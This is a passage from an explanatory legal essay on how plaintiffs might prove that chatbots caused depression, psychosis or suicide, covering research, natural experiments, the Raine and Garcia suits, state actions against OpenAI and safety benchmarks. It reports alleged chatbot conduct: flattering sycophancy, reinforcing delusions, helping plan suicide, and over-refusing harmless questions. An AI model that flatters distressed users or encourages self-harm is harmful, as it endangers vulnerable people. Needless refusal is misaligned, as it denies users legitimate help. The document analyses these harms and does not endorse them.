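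Defendants will often cite this study, and it is better evidence than the survey. A serious weakness is that only 16% of the participants returned for the follow-up, and people who had become severely depressed may have been among the least likely to return. The data also end in January 2025, before the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT notoriously flattering. Both studies covered adults and measured AI use in general, so someone who asks for a recipe every morning counts as a daily user, but has little in common with a girl who spends three hours a night with a companion app.

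Teenagers use chatbots for support, but much less is known about the effects. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found that most studies had measured use and symptoms at the same time. One exception followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later.

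One would expect that pattern from reverse causation, and it would be awkward for Tess's expert. She could reply that dependence on AI in general is not the same exposure as a companion app. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese vocational students, contains findings that each side could cite. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later became more socially anxious, but in one period they also became less lonely. The statistical model that would have separated changes within each student from lasting differences between students failed to produce a solution, so more anxious students may have sought more support all along.

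### Psychiatric records

Surveys contain few people with psychosis, so some researchers have searched hospital records instead. A team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region of Denmark. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the words appeared in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers judged that 38 of these patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions (11 patients). Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

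The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. Because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, the true number of cases could be much higher. Mentions of harmful use rose over time, but in *New research*, Aarhus University's press release on the study, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. A doctor can sensibly recommend caution on a suspicion, but an expert witness would need more evidence.

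Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) have since done a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They started with the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently set off or worsened psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms that were already present or emerging in 18 patients, and to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. If the same proportions hold among plaintiffs, most will have to argue that a chatbot aggravated their illness, as K.G.M. successfully did about social media.

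One finding looks like evidence of causation but has another explanation. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots only in passing. The researchers suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. But doctors are also likely to ask more about a psychotic patient's recent activities when they first meet him.

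Staff also recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The records cover about 40 months, 23 of them after the release, so an even spread over time would put 16 cases in that period. The excess may reflect GPT-4o's flattery, but by then many more people were using chatbots and psychiatrists had begun to hear about "AI psychosis". The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation. They also write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, including its 0.01% of messages, but a share of patients over three years isn't comparable to a share of messages.

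Cases that people volunteer are even weaker evidence. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 such reports. Respondents suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of them, but the answers depended heavily on whether the account was first-hand or second-hand, with a difference of 53.9 percentage points in how often the two groups mentioned isolation. Such reports can help researchers decide what to study, but they can't show how common the harm is or whether chatbots cause it.

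### How a natural experiment would work

A natural experiment avoids reverse causation by using a change that users did not choose. If a company alters its chatbot overnight, the new version reaches cheerful and miserable users alike, so a user's mood can't be the reason she received it. Other things may happen at the same time, so researchers also need a comparison group that the change did not affect.

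Character.AI's ban is a good candidate for a natural experiment. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that, from 25 November 2025, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Seventeen-year-olds therefore lost access that eighteen-year-olds kept. Suppose that hospitals treated 40 in every 10,000 seventeen-year-olds for depression in the six months before the ban and 37 in the six months after, while the figures for eighteen-year-olds were 42 and 41. The rate fell by 3 in the younger group and by 1 in the older one, so the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 2 per 10,000. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of the season, the news and anything else that influenced both groups equally.

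Real data would probably show a smaller fall than 2 from 40, which is 5%. If 5% of seventeen-year-olds had used Character.AI and it had doubled their risk, a perfect ban would reduce the whole group's rate by just under 5%. The actual ban was far from perfect, since a teenager could easily sign up with a false age or move to another chatbot. Researchers with the company's account records could concentrate on teenagers who had used the app and would have a much better chance of detecting an effect.

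Taking a chatbot away from someone is also different from their never having had one. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who relied on companion chatbots to cope and experienced age restrictions as the loss of that help. If depression rose after the ban, the chatbot might have been helping teenagers, or it might have made them so dependent that they suffered without it. Those explanations favour opposite sides in a lawsuit. The but-for question for Tess is how she would have been if Pally's maker had been careful from the start, and the effects of a ban in the eighth month can't fully show that.

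### GPT-4o's changes

OpenAI changed or withdrew GPT-4o several times, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) gives the dates. In April 2025 an update made the model too flattering, and OpenAI reversed it. In August 2025 the company removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o after users protested. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

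The April update is the most attractive to plaintiffs because it changed sycophancy, the trait many of them blame, and because users did not choose the change. But it lasted only a few days. In the example of 100 million users and 14,000 suicides a year, about 150 users would die by suicide in any four days, and that number would often vary by 12 or more, up or down, by chance. A 10% increase would add about 15 deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

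A surrogate outcome would be easier to study. OpenAI could check whether the share of users showing signs of psychosis or suicidal planning rose during those days and fell afterwards. With hundreds of millions of users, it could detect a very small change. It would have to account for the possibility that people confide more in a flattering chatbot, which would raise the number of flagged users even if nobody felt worse.

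The August removal offers a useful comparison because OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users. Paying and free users differ in many ways, but difference-in-differences requires only that the two groups would have changed in parallel if both had kept the same access. The February retirement is harder to use because the people still choosing GPT-4o by then were a devoted minority who had two weeks to prepare.

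Researchers have analysed some of these events, but mainly through what people posted online. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) covers a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. It uses an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes level or slope at a known date, to examine how the mood and topics of posts changed when GPT-5 arrived on 7 August. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) analyses 150 posts from the first two days. It stops there because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without announcing it, so a study lasting several weeks would have mixed reactions to different versions. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of different versions of Character.AI's app but does not follow individual users.

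*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional uses of ChatGPT began to increase in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release and long before the press covered such uses. This is decent evidence that the model changed how people used ChatGPT, but not that it injured them. Users' anger at losing a favourite model isn't evidence of injury either. No published study appears to have measured the effect of any of these changes, or of Character.AI's ban, on diagnoses, hospital admissions or deaths.

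Such a study might find nothing even if the effect is real. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* examines the introduction of the 988 crisis line in July 2022. States that had left more calls unanswered before then improved the most, but the researchers detected no fall in suicide deaths. Saffer (2026), in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, found no early evidence that the phone bans in force in 21 states by autumn 2025 had improved students' mental health, but stressed that the data covered too short a time to be conclusive. A chatbot company would cite a similar result in its defense, so an expert should work out in advance how small an effect her study could detect.

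### Company experiments and documents

Technology companies don't need natural experiments, because they routinely give a new version to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. OpenAI did this before it released the April 2025 update. It reported that May that the users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Such a test randomises the exposure whose effect a plaintiff wants to know. But OpenAI reported whether people liked the model, which is of little use for deciding whether it harmed them.

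Litigation over social media revealed that Meta had studied harm from Facebook. According to the plaintiffs' filings, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study the effects of stopping Facebook use. After a week without it, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and internally blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. But one employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison, and another likened keeping quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

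Meta's study is useful but modest evidence of an effect. Its value depends on whether participants were randomly assigned to stop using Facebook and on how many dropped out. Meta's objection has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. The published experiments share this weakness. In one of the largest, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Meta's study adds another short experiment to that research, with the advantage that the company had no motive to find harm.

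A Meta researcher's message calling a result causal proves that someone at the company believed it was, but the researcher may have been wrong. That belief still matters a great deal in court, because a company that knows of a danger may have to warn people about it, and a jury may award punitive damages if the company hides it instead. The school districts' lawyers arranged their argument accordingly in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), putting "Meta's knowledge of harms" in the part about breach of duty and most of the argument on causation much later.

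Experts sometimes blur the distinction between data in company documents and employees' opinions. Lembke (2025), in *Expert Report of Anna Lembke*, gives the opinion that the companies' own documents are evidence that their products are addictive. That is reasonable if a document contains data, such as how many users tried to cut down and failed. If it contains only an engineer's remark that the app is like a drug, it shows a jury only what the engineer thought. One way to check is to ask whether an epidemiologist would still want the document if every employee's opinion were deleted.

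OpenAI's weekly estimates likewise don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, but since October 2025 the company has been unable to deny knowing that many suicidal people use it. To show what it knew before then, plaintiffs will need internal records. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. That account is relevant to what OpenAI knew and how careful it was.

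OpenAI reports in the same post that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that broke the company's mental health guidelines by 65% to 80%. This is good evidence that the company could make a safer model. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective, but they may admit it if the company denies that a safer design was feasible. The update is also another natural experiment that only OpenAI can analyse properly. If bad replies make distressed people worse, people in distress just after the update should have recovered better than those in distress just before it.

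### The states' suits against OpenAI

Proof of what a company knew is most valuable in a deception case. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. They use the same outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints share long identical passages.

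The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were in fact harmful. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence and suicide. They also object to the claim that it is "trustworthy and reliable" and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app. In a second set of claims, they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Those claims require no evidence about anyone's mental health.

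As in the case about Pally's advertisement, the states can challenge a safety claim without proving that anyone fell ill. A state can try to show that OpenAI had no good basis for the claim when it made it. Under the federal rules that many states follow, a company that makes a factual claim about safety implies that it has evidence. Regulators usually expect that evidence to be scientific, so the lack of long trials with teenagers would count against OpenAI. A state can also use internal records to show that OpenAI had reason to believe its claim was false.

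The states have made their task harder by also alleging that the product is harmful. Some of this is easy to prove, since a transcript of ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice shows that it can do so, even if nobody followed the advice. Other allegations need much more evidence. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accuses ChatGPT of "coaching people to commit suicide", and OpenAI will certainly reply that it did not cause those deaths. The states also need to challenge specific statements, because courts tend to dismiss vague boasts about safety as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on.

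How much causal proof the states need depends on the remedy they seek. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Damages require more causal proof than penalties, though the loss could be the price of a subscription rather than an illness. An order to change ChatGPT's replies would raise First Amendment objections, and OpenAI could argue that correcting its advertising would be enough. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. It is hard to see how evidence of misleading safety claims could justify that restriction.

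OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It had also introduced a version called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. A judge may decide that these measures make a broad order unnecessary, but they don't change whether an earlier statement was true when OpenAI made it. The company added that "no system can be perfect", which would be a better defence if it had also told parents this whenever it called ChatGPT safe.

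## Proving that a chatbot harmed one person

Unlike a state in a deception case, Tess has to prove that Pally made her ill, and a bereaved family has to prove what caused one person's death. As of early December 2026, no court or jury appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or psychological injury. The best-known suits have settled or are at an early stage, so lawyers in these cases have to borrow methods from older litigation over drugs, chemicals and suicide.

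### Ruling causes in and out

Experts on specific causation mostly use differential aetiology. The expert lists the plausible causes of an illness, then uses the patient's history to rule out causes until only one remains or one has clearly contributed. Doctors diagnose diseases in a similar way, but they can often do so without finding the cause. A psychiatrist can establish that Tess has severe depression rather than a thyroid disorder, and treat her successfully, without knowing why she became depressed.

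Pally belongs on the list of possible causes only if other evidence shows that such an app can cause severe depression. An expert can't skip that step by ruling out every other known cause, because many people become depressed for no identifiable reason. She would still have to choose between Pally and an unknown cause.

Courts differ on how thoroughly an expert must rule out other causes. In *Engilis*, the court rejected the expert's opinion because he had not reliably ruled out obesity. A California appeals court was less strict in *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015). A jury had awarded $6.5 million to a man and his wife after he took a diabetes drug and developed bladder cancer, but the trial judge threw out the verdict because the expert had not adequately excluded other causes. The appeals court restored it, holding that an expert must address the alternatives that the evidence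 supports, but not every conceivable one.

The evidence in Tess's case supports two alternative causes, her earlier anxiety and her parents' separation. Her expert can't rule out either, and the substantial factor test doesn't require it, as K.G.M.'s win against Meta and YouTube showed. But the expert must explain why the anxiety and the separation would not have put Tess in hospital by themselves.

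Dates may help Tess more than a psychiatrist's general impression would. If she stopped seeing her friends two months before her parents separated, the separation can't have started her decline. If she stopped seeing them before she installed Pally, she can claim only that the app made things worse.

Experts on drug side effects also look at what happens when a patient stops taking the drug and then starts again. Suppose Tess recovers in hospital without her phone, relapses after she reinstalls Pally, and recovers again when she deletes it. The first recovery proves little, because the hospital also treated her and episodes of depression often end by themselves. The relapse and second recovery are harder to explain by other causes, although Tess may have reinstalled the app because she was already getting worse.

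The clinicians who treated Tess are useful witnesses because they wrote their notes before anyone hired a lawyer. Her doctor's notes from when she was thirteen show how serious her anxiety was, and the hospital's notes may record what she said about Pally on her first night there. But clinicians usually rely on the patient's account, and few routinely ask about chatbots. A treating psychiatrist who wants to testify that Pally caused the depression still needs a method that satisfies Rule 702 or the Sargon standard.

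### When the person has died

An investigator can't examine someone who has died by suicide, but can reconstruct the person's last months by interviewing relatives, friends and teachers and reading medical and school records. Psychologists in Los Angeles developed this method, called the psychological autopsy, in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether ambiguous deaths were suicides.

A psychological autopsy is less reliable for establishing why someone died, which is what a court in a chatbot case needs to know, than for helping a coroner determine how they died. Grieving relatives search their memories for an explanation, and those who are suing have money at stake. Once they know about the chatbot, they may remember the evenings the person spent typing and forget the argument at school. Courts have still sometimes accepted expert testimony based on this method. In *Jackson v. State*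 (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld a mother's conviction for child abuse after a psychiatrist used a psychological autopsy to link her treatment of her daughter to the girl's suicide.

A recent suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, shows how plaintiffs try to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI loses its most obvious defence. But police officers are not trained to find hidden depression, and teenagers can conceal it from their parents, so a careful investigator would also want to see Mathias's messages to his friends.

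The same group represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT brought on psychosis and are now recovering. Psychiatrists for both sides can interview them, which makes their cases easier to investigate in one respect.

### What relative risk says about one person

If an association in population data is causal, an expert can also calculate the probability of causation (PC) as PC = (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk.

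| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

Some courts look for a relative risk above 2 because the probability that the exposure caused the person's harm has to exceed 50%. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges required the families to show that the morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In the 2025 survey of American adults, the relative risk of depression in daily AI users was only about 1.2.

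Evidence about the individual can change the probability of causation. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 teenagers become severely depressed each year without Pally, and that heavy use of Pally adds 10. The relative risk is 1.5 and the probability of causation is 33%. If Tess's psychiatrist can rule out causes that account for half of the original 20 cases, 10 of those cases remain, along with the 10 that Pally adds, and the probability rises to 50%. This is why some courts accept a relative risk below 2 from a plaintiff who has eliminated other causes.

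Tess's anxiety could lower the probability of causation. Suppose that 40 in 1,000 girls with her history become depressed without Pally. If the app still adds 10 cases, the probability falls to 20%. But if Pally raises every girl's risk by half, it adds 20 cases in this group and the probability stays at 33%. Her expert would need a study that separated anxious teenagers from others to know which figure applies.

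The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to calling the formula's result a probability of causation. The formula counts only excess cases, those that would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. It misses people who would have fallen ill in that period anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure. For example, if 12 in 1,000 heavy users become severely depressed within a year, compared with 10 in 1,000 similar non-users, the formula gives 17%. But Pally may also have brought on the illness months early in five of the other ten depressed users. It would then have harmed 7 of the 12, or 58%, and the year-end totals would be the same.

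The objection matters legally because hastening an illness or a death is a harm, although the damages may differ. Greenland and Robins are right that a relative risk of 1.2 doesn't prove that the probability of causation is below one half, but it doesn't prove that the probability is higher either, and Tess has the burden of proof. She can use their argument to stop a judge from excluding her expert merely because the relative risk is below 2, but she would still need evidence about her own case to win.

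### What transcripts add

Plaintiffs in older media cases rarely knew exactly what the person had seen. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a teenager who had killed an elderly neighbour blamed three television networks for the violence he had watched since he was five. Nobody could have produced a record of what he watched over ten years or how he reacted to each programme. Cases about violent video games had a similar problem, because a receipt for a game doesn't show what happened when someone played it.

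An expert can use a full, timestamped chat transcript to measure the user's exposure to the chatbot, see how the user's mood changed, and check whether the chatbot or the user first raised a dangerous idea. The transcript also shows what information the company had. According to the parents' complaint in *Raine*, their son Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The complaint also says that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

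Jurors would have to read the conversations to interpret these counts. Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may have been in helpful replies, such as ones urging someone to call a crisis line. OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals to sources of help, but a referral does little good if a harmful answer follows it.

In an amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards in February 2025, and that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, the month he died. The share containing self-harm language allegedly rose from 1.6% to 17%. This sequence would be expected if the weaker safeguards harmed him, but it would also fit a boy who was becoming more depressed for other reasons and therefore wrote more.

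Transcripts can also show where an idea came from. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias Habib's ChatGPT sessions. Before he died, he wrote on the back of a painting that the "flourishing mind" suffers in the presence of man. Unless he met the idea elsewhere, perhaps at school, the overlap is unusually direct evidence that the chatbot influenced his thinking, but it is much weaker evidence that this influence led to his death.

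No transcript can show what the person would have done without the chatbot. A lonely teenager might have confided in a friend, found worse advice on a forum, or told nobody. An engineer could feed the same messages to a safer model to see how it would have replied, but couldn't find out how the teenager would have reacted. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit involving a conversation shortly before a death. That timing doesn't prove the chatbot caused the death, since some users of any popular chatbot will happen to talk to it shortly before they die.

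Transcripts leave out most of what happens offline, and people sometimes lie to chatbots or write fiction with them. Each side can also pick the passages that suit it from a long transcript. It would be better to have trained readers rate whole transcripts from users who came to harm and similar users who did not, without knowing which were which. The chatbot companies hold these transcripts, so plaintiffs would have to obtain them through discovery, probably with names removed.

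### OpenAI's answer in Raine

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI says that a full reading of Adam's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). Part of its evidence for other causes comes from the chats, in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively and says that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

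Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a real alternative cause, but they don't show that he would have died anyway. About one in five American high school students seriously considers suicide in a given year, and roughly 1 in 10,000 older teenagers dies by suicide. Even if every death occurred in that fifth, only about 1 in 2,000 of those students would die within the year. This low rate gives the Raines' lawyers limited help, however, because any one teenager's suicide is improbable beforehand, with or without a chatbot. The low starting risk matters less than how much ChatGPT raised it.

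Adam's unusual vulnerability is not a defence either. American courts generally hold defendants responsible for the harm they cause even if a less vulnerable person would have escaped it, so OpenAI has to argue that Adam's earlier troubles would have led to the same result without the conversations.

OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. Its terms required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a user's own carelessness normally reduces the damages rather than ending the case. OpenAI could easily have foreseen that some teenagers would ignore the terms and that unhappy people would talk about suicide, so this argument is much weaker than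 its argument about earlier risk factors.

### The coordinated cases

The state suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. The Raines opposed coordination, as did the bank suing for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the court found that the suits, which all concern GPT-4o, share questions of law and fact.

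The litigation has moved slowly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers at a July hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix counted five more suits filed by private plaintiffs against OpenAI in one week in October, and lawyers for Habib, Hill and Works expect those three cases to join the proceeding. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on causation or on any expert, and no trial date appears to be public.

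Even in a coordinated proceeding, each family has to prove its own case. Another court could also treat the same evidence differently. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause a federal suit over the deaths of Soelberg and his mother while the state litigation continued, without deciding whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. An expert on those deaths might therefore have to satisfy both the Sargon standard in state court in San Francisco and Rule 702 in federal court.

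### When suicide breaks the chain

A family can prove that someone would have lived without the chatbot and still lose on proximate cause, because judges traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused a mental illness so severe that the person couldn't resist the impulse, and when the defendant, such as a hospital or jail, had a duty to prevent the suicide.

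The exception for severe mental illness could help a family whose experts show that a chatbot brought on psychosis. It fits poorly when the person was depressed but planned the death over several weeks. It is uncertain whether the exception for defendants with a duty applies, because a chatbot is not a hospital. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI can compare itself to the church. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the church allegedly did too little, whereas they accuse ChatGPT of making things worse, and that a manufacturer must make its product reasonably safe whether or not it offers therapy.

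A foreseeable suicide often leaves the causal chain intact, because a company can't easily call an event independent if it should have expected it. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old blamed his suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's songs. A California appeals court ruled against them, partly because the musician and record companies could not have foreseen that a listener would respond this way. A chatbot maker has a weaker defense than Osbourne did, because a user may tell the chatbot that he is suicidal before it replies. If OpenAI's systems did flag 377 messages, the company will have trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

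But evidence that a death was foreseeable can make causation harder to prove. Adam Raine's repeated mentions of suicide help his parents show that his death was foreseeable, but OpenAI cites his long-standing suicidal thoughts as another cause. The Habib family may have the opposite problem. If Mathias had no earlier troubles and talked mostly about philosophy, his family has fewer alternative causes to rule out, but OpenAI can argue that it had no warning.

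A Massachusetts criminal case shows that words alone can be a legal cause of suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the state's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had told her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide after he had stopped. The trial judge convicted her for what she did at that moment, not for her many earlier texts encouraging him. Nobody recorded the call, so the prosecution relied on a message she later sent to a friend. If a chatbot talked a user back into suicide after he had changed his mind, the transcript would show it. That transcript would be far stronger evidence than one in which the chatbot only sympathised with the user's despair.

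### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first chatbot suit to attract wide attention ended before anyone could test such evidence at trial. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed.

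The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates the decision. Judge Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could argue the point again. She treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. A weak age check is plainly a defect in the app, but a chatbot's declaration of love could be classed as either a defect or an expression.

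A company can be sued for negligence even if its software counts as a service, contrary to what Futurism suggests. People often sue doctors and other service providers for negligence. Strict liability requires a product, but plaintiffs don't have to prove that the maker was careless. They have to prove causation for both kinds of claim.

Conway decided only that Garcia had alleged enough about causation. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes the factual allegations are true, so Garcia did not yet have to produce an expert or rule out other causes. Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which helped represent Garcia, stresses that the founders had to answer in a Florida court because of their personal involvement in the app. That could matter to other plaintiffs if a company runs out of money, but it doesn't make causation easier to prove.

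The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case ended in a dismissal in October 2026. No jury decided why Sewell died.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. The filing is evidence that lawsuits are expensive, but it doesn't show that the company accepts its chatbots harmed anyone. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it hopes to find a buyer and will close the platform if it can't.

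Bankruptcy automatically halts most suits against the company, though usually not those against other defendants such as Google. It may matter as much for evidence, because a plaintiff's transcripts, and the account records that could show what happened to teenagers after the ban on open-ended chats, may pass to a buyer or disappear when the platform closes. Lawyers who need these records should ask the bankruptcy court now to order them preserved.

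### The European alternative

The European Union is about to make causation easier to prove in some cases. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and lets people claim compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link but, as under strict liability in the United States, doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and they must presume causation in two situations.

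One applies when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. This will help the owner of a battery that catches fire more than it would help Tess. If scientists don't know whether a flattering chatbot causes severe depression, a judge can't easily find that her depression is typical of the harm flattery causes.

The other presumption is more promising for Tess. A court must presume the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the link only by explaining how an AI system works internally. National courts will have to decide what "likely" means. If they require a probability above one half, the presumption adds little to the American standard. If they accept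 less, Tess could win in Europe with evidence that would fail in California. The company can still rebut the presumption, for instance with records that show she was already severely depressed before she installed Pally.

The directive won't help people whom GPT-4o harmed, because OpenAI put that model on the market long before December 2026. Makers of newer chatbots can point to the preamble, which says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the older directive, that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot maker can argue that a chatbot's replies are information too. A claimant could answer that she is suing over the software that generated the replies, much as Garcia's claims had to rest on defects in the app.

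## What current chatbot safety tests can prove

In Europe and the United States, a claimant usually has to show both what was wrong with a chatbot and what it did to her. Safety tests can help show what was wrong. Testers send a chatbot prepared messages and score its replies. A bad score can be evidence of a defect, a foreseeable risk or a false safety claim, and a better score for another model can be evidence that a safer design was possible. But these tests can't show that a chatbot injured anyone, because nobody in distress takes part.

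### Single questions

The simplest tests send one message at a time. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a study of 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky each question was, from very low to very high. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or responded another way, such as by refusing or suggesting a hotline. None of the three directly answered any very-high-risk question. In the next-highest category, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

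A plaintiff could use the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini to argue that a safer design already existed. But Gemini often declined to answer low-risk questions too, and a chatbot that won't discuss suicide at all is not obviously better. The study also can't show that a direct answer was harmful, because the clinicians rated the questions rather than the replies.

Anthropic tests whether Claude, its chatbot, misses signs of risk or refuses harmless messages. It writes test messages that show clear risk, harmless ones (about research on suicide prevention, for example) and ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clear-risk messages and refused only 0.075% of the harmless ones. These are good results, but a 1.4% failure rate would still mean 14,000 bad replies to a million clear-risk messages. The law doesn't demand a perfect product, so that wouldn't make Claude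 defective, but Anthropic would struggle to argue that such a reply was unforeseeable.

### Simulated users

People in crisis often hint at what is wrong over a long conversation, so some testers have a second model play the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, which so far covers only suicide risk. One model plays a user from a written profile, another judges each conversation, and the software combines the judgements into a rating of the chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health care company. Spiral-Bench, by the developer Sam Paech, uses a similar setup to test whether chatbots reinforce a suggestible user's delusions.

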